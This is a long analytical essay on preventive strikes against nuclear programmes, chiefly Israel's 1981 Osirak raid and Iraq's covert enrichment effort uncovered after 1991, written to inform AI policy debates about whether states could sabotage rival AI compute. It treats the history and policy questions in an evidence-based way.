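# Military Strikes on Hidden and Buried Nuclear Facilities, and What They Imply for Striking AI Compute

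## What must a strike do to stop a weapons programme?

Several states have bombed another country's nuclear facilities to keep it from building nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a secret reactor at Al Kibar in Syria in 2007. A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War of 1991, and inspectors then found a programme far larger than the attackers had known about. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and war resumed in 2026. The attacks had very different results, in large part because the target states planned to obtain the material for a bomb in different ways.

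A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose atoms split when hit by neutrons and release more neutrons, sustaining a chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides the work into three stages: producing the fissile material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile. Production is the hardest stage and the easiest to see from outside, so attackers target reactors and enrichment plants. Design work leaves far fewer traces, and a state can do it well before it has any fissile material, as Iraq did.

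A nuclear bomb takes only a small amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, defines a "significant quantity" in its 2022 safeguards glossary as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. With that much or more, the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

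### Plutonium from a reactor

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can sustain one. The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb is that a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. A 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time therefore makes about 10 kg a year (30 × 0.9 × 365 ≈ 9,900 grams), enough for one or two weapons. A 400-megawatt reactor makes enough for ten to twenty weapons a year.

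Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, a study of how to police a ban on producing fissile material, lists cooling towers, ponds and river or sea water as the usual outlets for a reactor's heat. Satellites can watch all of them. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* uses declassified spy-satellite pictures to show that the vapour plume from a large cooling tower is visible at a resolution of one metre. The plume appears only when the reactor is running, so an attacker who wants to strike before it starts has to recognise the reactor by other means.

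A reactor is also slow to replace. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2025, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp estimated that getting even a small dedicated reactor running takes five to ten years. A reactor that burns natural uranium typically needs heavy water or ultra-pure graphite, which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export only under inspection.

The plutonium leaves the reactor inside intensely radioactive fuel. A second plant has to dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Big reprocessing plants are conspicuous. Zhang describes the one at Seversk in Russia as a canyon-like building more than 800 metres long, with a very high stack. But a crude plant could be much harder to spot. Kemp mentioned a design that uses stainless-steel drums from the dairy industry. Since the reprocessing plant may be hard to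 find, the reactor is the obvious target.

### Uranium from centrifuges

The other route is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share to under 5% for most power reactors and to about 90%, called weapons-grade, for bombs. Nearly all enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges.

A centrifuge is a tube that spins in a vacuum, its wall moving at up to about a kilometre per second. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 press closer to the wall, and gas circulating along the tube multiplies that small difference, so one pipe can draw off enriched gas at one end and another can remove depleted gas at the other. A single machine achieves little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in parallel to handle more gas and in series to raise the enrichment. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates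 that reaching 90% enrichment takes 40 to 90 stages in series.

Kemp compared a centrifuge plant with K-25, which the United States built at the end of the Manhattan Project and which used an older method, gaseous diffusion. K-25 covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and could make material for 20 bombs a year. About 2,500 centrifuges can now do the same in a hall the size of a school gymnasium, using as much electricity as an ordinary office building. Kemp assumes good machines, however. With the early design that Pakistan copied from Europe, nearly 6,000 centrifuges would produce roughly 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, enough for about three bombs.

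Even so, a centrifuge plant needs very little power. One that makes about 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90% each year draws 50 to 100 kilowatts, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's figures. The 30-megawatt reactor gives off several hundred times as much heat to produce material for a roughly similar number of bombs.

Centrifuges are also interchangeable, so destroying a third of them removes about a third of the output, and workshops elsewhere can keep making rotors. The same machines can serve civil or military ends. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a plant sized to fuel one power reactor could enrich enough uranium for about twenty bombs a year, and civil and military plants differ only in their piping. Kemp estimates that a prepared operator could convert a centrifuge plant to military use in about a day.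 Converting a diffusion plant would take about a year.

Foreign governments have been slow to find these plants. By Kemp's count, Libya's centrifuge work went undetected for 16 years and China's for about 21, and US intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. Iran's programme came to light after about six years, and only because intelligence services were already watching some of the people involved.

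### What there is to destroy

A reactor's core, vessel and cooling circuits sit in one place and are almost inseparable from the building, so if a strike wrecks them, the owner has to rebuild from the start, which takes years. A reactor that has not yet run holds no plutonium for the owner to rescue. Once it has run, the owner may already have moved some of the used fuel and the plutonium in it, and bombing can scatter radioactive material over the surroundings.

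The hall may be the least important part of a centrifuge plant, because almost any sturdy hall will do, including one under a mountain. The centrifuges matter more, and they are delicate. Their rotors tend to fail while speeding up or slowing down, so a strike that only cuts the power may ruin many centrifuges without bringing down the roof. How fast the owner recovers then depends on spare centrifuges and on the workshops that make new ones, which the attacker may not have found.

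Enriched uranium is harder to deal with because it is easy to move. A significant quantity of weapons-grade metal would fill about a litre and a half, and a lorry can carry the bulkier gas cylinders. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, and uranium enriched below 20% in three to twelve months. Those estimates assume that the state has every plant it needs and has already tested the processes. Bombing may have destroyed some of those plants, so the figures are better read as minimum times after a strike. A surviving stock of low-enriched uranium is also valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that feeding it to centrifuges instead of natural uranium can more than double their output of weapons-grade material.

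Knowledge of how to build centrifuges survives almost any strike. In Kemp's survey of past programmes, states took about 24 months on average to get from nothing to a centrifuge good enough for a plant making bomb material. The slowest, Australia, took about six years and never employed more than six people on the work. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, had already concluded from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Centrifuges that last are harder to build. Kemp told his students that Japan built a large plant and almost all of it broke after a while. Experience therefore helps, and a state that has run centrifuges for years keeps that experience after a strike destroys its centrifuge halls.

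### Safeguards

The usual way to hold back a weapons programme is through safeguards rather than bombing. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors measure stocks, apply seals, review camera footage and compare the results with the operators' records, but they cannot physically stop anyone. The IAEA says the aim is to deter states through the risk of early detection, which is of little use unless other governments act on what the inspectors find. A state can also build up a stock under inspection, leave the treaty and keep the stock. Until the 1990s inspectors looked mainly at sites that states had declared. After undeclared programmes were discovered, including Iraq's,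 the agency adopted the model Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of those also had an additional protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states.

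### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A preventive strike is meant to remove a capability before it exists or matures, when no attack by the target is imminent. An example is bombing a reactor that might produce enough plutonium for a weapon some years later. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striking state believes is imminent, for example by bombing missiles while their crews fuel them for launch. Governments have a motive to blur the two, because a claim of imminence makes an attack easier to justify.

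A pre-emptive strike works or fails within hours or days. The success of a preventive strike is harder to judge because it depends on what the target would have done over several years had it not been attacked, which nobody can observe.

### Four questions, and what counts as stopping

The strikes since 1981 become easier to compare with the same four questions in hand:

- What force did the attacker need? A few aircraft can wreck an exposed reactor. A hardened facility, one that rock, soil or concrete protects against bombing, may call for weapons that very few states own.
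- What did the attacker have to know? The location comes first, then the purpose of the building and often its layout. After the strike comes damage assessment, the attempt to establish what the bombs destroyed, and this may be harder than finding the target was.
- When did the strike have to come? With a reactor there is a fairly clear deadline, the day it starts up. Enrichment has no such day. The stock grows, the state learns, and the machines may move underground.
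- What happened to the programme afterwards? The answer covers reconstitution, meaning the rebuilding of a programme after an attack, and any change in how badly the leadership wants a weapon.

Whether a strike stopped a weapons programme takes longest to answer and is the question most often skipped. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) explains that the 1981 raid on Osiraq looked like a success because it needed only a handful of aircraft, the attackers lost nobody, there was little collateral damage, and it supposedly delayed Iraq's bomb by many years. Observers could check the force used and the losses almost at once, but the claimed delay depends on what happened over the following decade, and Reiter thinks the claim is wrong.

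Destroying a facility, delaying a programme and denying a capability are separate achievements, and the first does not guarantee either of the others. Delay is the difference between the date the state would have had a weapon without the strike and the date it gets one after the strike. Suppose a reactor would have led to a bomb in eight years. If the state responds to its destruction by building a secret enrichment plant that succeeds in twelve, the strike has delayed the bomb by four years. If the strike shocks the leadership into spending so much more that the plant succeeds in six, the state gets the bomb two years earlier. If inspectors or a fuel supplier would have stopped the reactor from ever yielding a bomb, the strike has gained no time, even if it destroyed the reactor completely. Most disputes over these cases are about the first date, which is always an estimate.

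Denial is more demanding than delay and prevents success for as long as the denying state keeps acting, whether through repeated strikes, intrusive inspections, a blockade or occupation. A delay can be enough if something else happens during it, such as a change of government, a settlement or a war. But the target also uses the delay. Reiter observes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all began dispersing and concealing their nuclear facilities after 1981, so a later attacker is likely to face a harder target.

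### Why AI policy writers study these cases

Advanced AI also depends on a scarce physical input. Developers train and run their models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the power and cooling they need. Much of it is in data centres, which are buildings or campuses that house large numbers of these chips. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with access can copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium as an input that states will want to control, and argues that rivals could sabotage a threatening AI project, in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. How far the nuclear record supports this argument depends on whether compute is more like a reactor or a hall of centrifuges, and on what destroying chips achieves once copies of the weights exist elsewhere.

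## Did bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981 stop Iraq's bomb programme?

Supporters of preventive strikes cite Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor more than any other case. The bombing took less than two minutes, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But ten years later, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was far larger than on the day of the raid. Whether the raid helped depends on what Saddam Hussein would have gained from Osirak if Israel had not bombed it.

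### What France sold

Iraq had asked for a better source of plutonium than Osirak. According to Reiter, its negotiators wanted a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would not supply one, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor of its Osiris type (hence the name Osirak), with a smaller one beside it. The fuel in such a reactor sits in a pool of ordinary water, and scientists use the neutrons to test materials. Osirak's nominal output was 70 megawatts of heat, though Reiter notes that an attachment containing heavy water would have held it to 40.

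The reactor's fuel was uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons-grade, so Iraq could have tried to make a bomb straight from fresh fuel. CIA analysts estimated in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that a core load held about 12 kg, and Iraq would have needed more than two loads to reach the IAEA's significant quantity. Iraq could instead have tried to make plutonium, but fuel this highly enriched contains very little uranium-238, so it makes almost no plutonium itself. Iraq would have had to load natural uranium into empty positions in the core, or pack a "blanket" of it around the outside, and then extract the plutonium in shielded laboratories called hot cells, which it was buying from Italy.

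### Sabotage, a murder and Iran's raid

Israel spent years trying to stop the project before bombing the reactor. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) lists appeals to France, Italy, West Germany and the United States from 1975 onwards, none of which stopped the sale. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor cores as they awaited shipment at La Seyne-sur-Mer in France. In June 1980 Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer working for Iraq, was murdered in a Paris hotel room. He had come to oversee the first delivery of fuel. Two months later bombs went off at SNIA Techint, the Italian company making the hot cells, and scientists and technicians on the project received threatening letters.

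Ford calls Israel's part in these events unproven. But in an introduction carried by Shafaq News as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes both the explosion in France and the killing of a leading scientist to Israel. Neither event stopped the work for long, and by July 1980 Iraq had the reactor and the first shipment of fuel.

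Iran attacked next, eight days into its war with Iraq. At dawn on 30 September 1980, four F-4 Phantom jets crossed the border, and two dropped low and bombed Tuwaitha, the research centre outside Baghdad where Osirak stood. The CIA reported the next day that the jets had hit only secondary buildings. According to witness accounts in Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012), two bombs hit the reactor dome and bounced off, and the raid damaged the cooling plant and the waste stores. About 400 French staff left the country, though Reiter notes that some technicians stayed and kept access to the fuel. Iraq then barred IAEA inspectors for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Iranian aircraft returned in November to photograph the reactor, and if Iranian accounts are right, Iran passed the pictures to Israel.

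### The raid of 7 June 1981

Israeli planners considered sending commandos but gave up the idea because it would have taken more than 200 people, over 1,000 km from home, and they doubted that so many could keep the secret. They also rejected their older F-4s, the only aircraft they had that could deliver guided weapons, because the F-4 could barely reach Baghdad and bad weather might have disrupted the guidance. They chose new F-16s with unguided bombs, and the pilots practised for more than nine months, diving on a radar dome in the Negev desert that looked much like the reactor.

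Eight F-16s and six F-15 escorts took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai. They flew over Jordan and Saudi Arabia for roughly an hour and a half, about 30 metres above the desert, with radios silent and radars off. Near the target, the escorts climbed to watch for Iraqi fighters and jam Iraqi radar. The F-16s climbed to just under 1,500 metres, then dived. Each dropped two 2,000-pound bombs with slightly delayed fuses to deepen the crater. According to Ford, 14 of the 16 bombs struck within about nine metres of the reactor's centre. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

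Israel needed little intelligence work to find the reactor, because its builders and location were publicly known and IAEA inspectors visited it. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) describes one of the site's about 150 French and Italian technicians looking at the domed complex from a café terrace. The reactor was also in a single exposed building that ordinary bombs could reach.

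Even so, the CIA analysts judged that many underground components had suffered little or no damage, although the bombs had destroyed the containment vessel and the control room. They estimated that France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. By that estimate, the bombs alone would have delayed Iraq only briefly, and the loss became permanent only because France, after some years of negotiation, did not rebuild the reactor.

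### Why Israel struck before the reactor started

In a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, the Israeli government said that it attacked before the reactor started running because bombing it afterwards would have spread lethal radioactive fallout over Baghdad. It said it had expected the reactor to start in early July or early September 1981.

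The National Security Archive notes that the reactor's start date is disputed, and the physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the wreck in December 1982, rejected the claim about fallout over the city. Starting the reactor would not by itself have given Iraq a bomb. Some of Prime Minister Menachem Begin's military and intelligence advisers questioned the need for a strike because they did not expect Iraq to have enough material for a weapon before 1985. The start date was the deadline for bombing the reactor without a radiation hazard, and it fell years before Israel would have had to act to stop a weapon.

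The fuel already in Iraq was a separate worry. In October 1980 Israel's ambassador in Washington told Begin that Iraq held 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which would have been enough for a bomb. Reiter puts the amount shipped at about 12 kg. Bombing the reactor did not eliminate this material, and Iraq still held several kilograms of enriched uranium under IAEA supervision in the following years.

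Begin also had an election three weeks away and had trailed in the polls in May. Ford, who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, concludes that domestic politics influenced the timing more than Iraq's progress did. That may be too strong, since Ford also reports that Israel first meant to strike in October 1980.

### The case that the raid gained a decade

Ford estimates that the raid delayed Iraq's bomb programme by at least five to ten years. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to fifteen. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's argument for a long delay the most developed. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak, Iraq's route to plutonium, forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which brought supply, scientific and engineering problems that it could not overcome. On this view, Iraq therefore had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait. Even a modest delay was enough,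 because defeat in 1991 brought inspections and sanctions that kept Iraq from ever finishing one.

This argument depends on Osirak having been a serious source of plutonium. Estimates of how much it could have produced differ widely. Most of those below come from Reiter's survey, and the CIA's come from its 1983 assessment. All of them assume that nobody stopped the work.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to reach 8 kg |
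|---|---|---|
| CIA, using only empty positions in the core | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for a single warhead. Tamsett assumed 25 kg a year, far more than anyone else. The rule of thumb of one gram per megawatt-day gives about that much for a 70-megawatt reactor running all year, but it suits reactors fuelled with natural uranium, unlike Osirak. Much of the spread in the table comes from different assumptions about whether Iraq could have put a uranium blanket around the core, which depended on who was monitoring the reactor.

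### Would French and IAEA controls have held?

Reiter thinks French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have detected an attempt to make plutonium for a bomb at Osirak. In Reiter's account, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians were at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have watched the pool between visits. Plutonium production would also have used up fuel unusually fast. CIA analysts expected that running the reactor steadily at full power would take about six core loads, where France would normally supply three or four. They also strongly doubted that Iraq could hide a blanket of uranium, placed around the core to produce plutonium, from the French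 or the IAEA. If France had discovered the effort, it could have cut off the fuel.

Iraq might instead have expelled the foreigners and run the reactor openly for plutonium. The CIA's figures suggest that this would have produced little. Six core loads in a year would yield at most 10 kg of plutonium, so one load would yield less than 2 kg. France had promised to send the fuel in small batches to guard against this.

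France had also taken precautions in secret. In July 1980 a senior French official told American diplomats that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, according to a declassified cable cited in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021). Irradiation makes fuel dangerous to handle and much harder to turn into a bomb. The official said France could not defend itself by publicising all its precautions, because the Iraqis did not know about some of them. It remains unclear whether France told Israel, so Israel may have bombed the reactor without knowing how far France had gone to keep the fuel from being used in a bomb.

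Another of Reiter's arguments is weaker. He argues that even without the raid, France might have switched Iraq during the 1980s to Caramel, a French fuel enriched to about 7%. JTA's *France Places Conditions on Reconstructing Iraq's Nuke Reactor* reports that France did require Caramel and permanent IAEA control as conditions for rebuilding. Caramel could not be used directly in a bomb, but five scientists quoted in JTA's *Scientists Warn Against Selling Even Low Grade Nuclear Fuel to Iraq* objected that Iraq could still make plutonium by adding a layer of natural uranium, and the CIA analysts agreed. Even with Caramel, preventing Iraq from making plutonium would have depended on the inspectors.

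The controls had other gaps. Iraq had already shut inspectors out once, after the Iranian raid, although the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. In the House of Commons in October 1980, the MP Ian Mikardo asked why anyone should expect Iraq to honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it had just broken other treaties by invading Iran (Hansard, 1980). Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told the US Congress that inspections would probably fail, though critics pointed out that he had never worked on Iraq for the agency. Iraq had agreed to let French technicians inspect the site only until 1989. After that, it would have had a working reactor, several years' experience with it, and possibly fewer foreigners on site.

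The controls at Osirak would probably have remained effective through most of the 1980s, and longer if France had kept control of the fuel. The IAEA failed to notice Iraq's secret programme later in the decade, but this does not show that it would have missed diversion at Osirak. Osirak was a declared site, where diversion would have been much harder to hide than work at a site the agency did not know about.

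### What Iraq did after the raid

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each side's case. Using new Iraqi sources and interviews with several scientists from the programme, she finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Fields, summarising Braut-Hegghammer's findings in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, writes that the pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized" before the raid. Afterwards Saddam formally set up a secret programme and oversaw it personally, and its scientists worked on several enrichment methods at once in case some failed. The spending continued even as the war with Iran strained the budget.

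Reiter describes the same shift through the career of Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam brought him back in September 1981, said that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel, and made secretly building a weapon the goal. Jafar later ran the programme. By Reiter's figures, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter does not date either pair of numbers, so they show how large the effort became but not how much of the growth the raid caused.

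According to Daragahi, the State Department's intelligence branch wrote in August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest in a weapon. American analysts took longer to detect the programme itself. The raid had destroyed a reactor that foreign governments could watch, and in June 1983, nearly two years after Jafar's release, the CIA still found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

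*Osirak Revisited* (Lewis, 2005) treats this as the main loss. Lewis, an arms control specialist, points out that Iraqi scientists all dated the covert enrichment effort to the days after the raid. Lewis would rather have faced a plutonium reactor under safeguards than a secret enrichment programme.

### Would Saddam have sought a bomb anyway?

Iraq's ambition to build a bomb certainly predated the raid. In 1975 Saddam publicly called the purchase from France "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq's request for a gas-graphite reactor also fits a weapons programme better than a research programme. *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979), a report by the US Director of Central Intelligence, found no hard evidence that Iraq was set on a weapon, but concluded from the breadth of its nuclear purchases that it was covertly seeking the capability.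 Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, claims that Saddam ordered a weapon outright in December 1979, but he is a poor witness. A former co-author came to think that Hamza had exaggerated, and Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar.

Claims by scientists that there was no weapons programme before the raid also call for some caution, because many of them appeared after the 2003 invasion, when the scientists had reason to present the programme as a response to an attack. But their accounts fit the slow progress of the work before June 1981. They also fit Jafar's imprisonment, since a leader in a hurry for a bomb would be unlikely to keep the country's best nuclear physicist in prison.

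Iraq would probably have tried to build a bomb eventually even without the raid. Iran's revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in one, and the war with Iran lasted until 1988. If Osirak had proved too closely watched, a secret programme was the obvious next step. Reiter accepts this possibility but argues that the raid made the secret programme start sooner, which seems right. The raid gave Saddam a reason to spend heavily on a weapon and put Jafar to work on it, while Iraq's continued membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped it look innocent.

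The raid's effect on when Iraq could have had a bomb is harder to determine. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have 1,000 centrifuges ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, thought that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. The raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade only if Osirak would have given Iraq one by about 1985. To meet that date, Iraq would have had to produce about as much plutonium as Israel estimated, avoid detection and finish a bomb design. The finished design seems the least likely of the three. In 1991, after years of heavy spending, Iraqi scientists had still not fully developed the shaped explosives that compress the core or the device that supplies the first neutrons.

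Defenders of the raid can argue that Iraq's weapon designers would have worked faster with plutonium on the way. Even so, the first 8 kg would have arrived in 1985 or 1986 at the Iraqis' own estimate of 2 kg a year, and unfinished design work could easily have delayed a usable weapon until about 1990. On those assumptions, which include four years of undetected diversion, the raid gained perhaps five years. If the controls had held, as the evidence suggests they would have for most of the decade, Osirak would have produced no bomb, and the raid's main effect was to start the enrichment programme earlier. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991. The programme ended only after the war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed.

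## How did Iraq's hidden programme escape detection until 1991, and what ended it?

Foreign governments saw little of the secret enrichment programme that Iraq began after losing Osirak. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the coalition's air planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). By the end of October, inspectors had found 21.

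### A method from the 1940s

In late 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the ways of enriching uranium and chose electromagnetic separation. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, in machines called calutrons. A calutron vaporises a uranium compound in a vacuum chamber and gives the uranium atoms an electric charge. A high voltage then accelerates them into a magnetic field, which bends their path into a circle. The radius of the circle grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238 follows a path about 0.6% wider than uranium-235 does. In Iraq's largest machines the circle had a radius of 1.2 metres, so after half a turn the two beams were about 15 mm apart and could be collected in separate pockets.

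By the figures in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), one of the large machines working as designed would have collected about 2 kg of uranium a month, of which only 14 grams was uranium-235. Iraq planned 70 of them at its main plant, enough to collect about 12 kg of uranium-235 a year (70 × 14 × 12 ≈ 11,800 grams). Twenty smaller machines would have raised the product to weapons-grade. At 12 kg a year, the plant would have needed about two years to reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, though Iraq's own goal was 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

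The United States gave up calutrons for bulk enrichment soon after the Second World War because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. Western analysts came to consider them obsolete, and few expected a new nuclear programme to depend on them. The method's age helped Iraq, because the United States had declassified much of the technology and the main equipment was not on export-control lists. Calutrons also have no fast-moving parts, so inexperienced engineers could build prototypes in Iraqi workshops. If one machine broke down, the others could keep running.

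One early sign came in the spring of 1979, when an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked how its staff had built a particular large magnet. André Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons and tried without success to raise the alarm. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, argue that Western governments must have known about the calutrons and found the programme useful as a pretext for war. The visit suggests Iraq was interested in calutrons before the Osirak raid. But questions about a magnet whose design was in the open literature are thin evidence of a bomb programme, and judging by the short target list of 1991, Western governments much more likely did not know about the calutrons.

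Jafar Dhia Jafar's group first separated uranium in January 1986 and then ran experimental machines at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood. A Yugoslav firm built the main plant's buildings at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and Iraq began a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km to the north-west. Even in Tarmiya's best month, November 1990, its eight installed machines produced only 150 grams of uranium enriched to about 4%, roughly a twentieth of their design output. By the start of the war, the entire calutron effort had made about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium.

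### Centrifuges and a bomb design

Iraq also tried gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and lasers, but its other serious effort was in centrifuges. A group under Mahdi al-Ubeidy, who had fallen out with Jafar, began the work in 1987 at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. The group made little progress until 1988, when a German company, H+H Metalform, introduced it to German centrifuge specialists. These specialists supplied classified drawings, sample components and about 160 secret technical reports. In 1989 about 20 Iraqis took courses at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge cascades. By their own account, the trainees slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of the pipes.

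With this help Iraq had several reliable centrifuge designs by 1990, but no plant. It hoped to have 1,000 machines by about 1994, which were to make 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

Iraq told inspectors that it did not formally decide to build weapons until 1988, with the first due by the summer of 1991. Its main site for designing and making them was Al Atheer, south of Baghdad. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 cm across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which could carry a warhead no more than about 80 cm across.

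### Hidden beside the inspectors

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s to check Iraq's research reactors and their fuel. The calutrons were running in another building on the same site. The inspectors checked only declared material and had no routine access to buildings where Iraq had declared none. Iraq had also bought about 250 tons of uranium ore concentrate that was not subject to safeguards, so it could feed undeclared uranium into the calutrons, which it had not declared either, without creating a discrepancy in its declared accounts.

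Iraqi scientists even misused equipment at Tuwaitha that the IAEA knew about. They irradiated uranium in a research reactor and recovered about five grams of plutonium from it in shielded laboratories. That was far too little for a weapon, but the work was useful practice. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) collection of extracts from the agency's reports, describes the episode.

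Iraq had to hide the plants outside Tuwaitha from satellites and foreign visitors. It buried the power lines to Tarmiya so that nobody could use them to estimate the plant's electricity consumption, and it used only Iraqi workers to build Ash Sharqat. Drawing directly on the lesson of the 1981 strike, Jafar's planners wanted two plants so that one might survive if an enemy found and bombed the other. Until the late 1980s, Western governments believed that the programme was mostly dormant.

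### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

The enrichment plants were years from producing enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Albright estimates that Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kg before mid-1993 from natural uranium, or before 1992 if Iraq had found low-enriched uranium to feed it. Because the machines broke down so often, Albright would add at least a year or two to both dates.

Iraq's faster option was to take the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq still held about 12 kg of lightly irradiated French fuel shipped for Osirak and nearly 14 kg of fresh, less enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, the leadership ordered a crash programme to extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich some of it further and build one bomb within six months.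 Together, the two batches contained less uranium-235 than the IAEA's significant quantity, so Iraq could waste little of it.

By January 1991 the crash programme was several months late. Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to have finished an explosive device before the summer or the end of that year, and a missile warhead would have taken much longer. The IAEA's inspectors judged that Iraq could have completed a bomb design by the middle or end of 1991 only if it solved some remaining technical problems. The U.S. Air Force survey therefore overstated the designers' progress when it concluded in 1993 that Iraq lacked only the uranium.

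Iraq may therefore have been six months to a year from a single crude device, with no quick way to make a second. Safeguards had not prevented this, though inspectors would probably have noticed that the fuel was missing.

### What the bombers knew and hit

On 16 January 1991, the eve of the air war, the target list included two nuclear sites, Tuwaitha and the uranium works at Al Qaim in the far west. Planners added others during the war and had eight by the end. The table combines the U.S. Air Force survey, a July 2000 review by the CIA's Persian Gulf War Illnesses Task Force (*Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf*, 2000), and Pentagon statements reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991).

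| Site | What Iraq did there | What happened in the air war |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Reactors and first calutrons | On the first target list; heavily bombed |
| Al Qaim | Extracted uranium from phosphate | On the first target list; heavily damaged |
| Tarmiya | Main calutron plant | Added as a suspected nuclear site; heavily damaged |
| Ash Sharqat | Second calutron plant, unfinished | Bombed as a suspected missile site |
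| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Made uranium feed for calutrons | Heavily damaged |
| Al Atheer | Weapon design and production | Not on the first list; bombed during the war |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge factory, unfinished | Not bombed; taken for an ordinary factory |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development | Not bombed |

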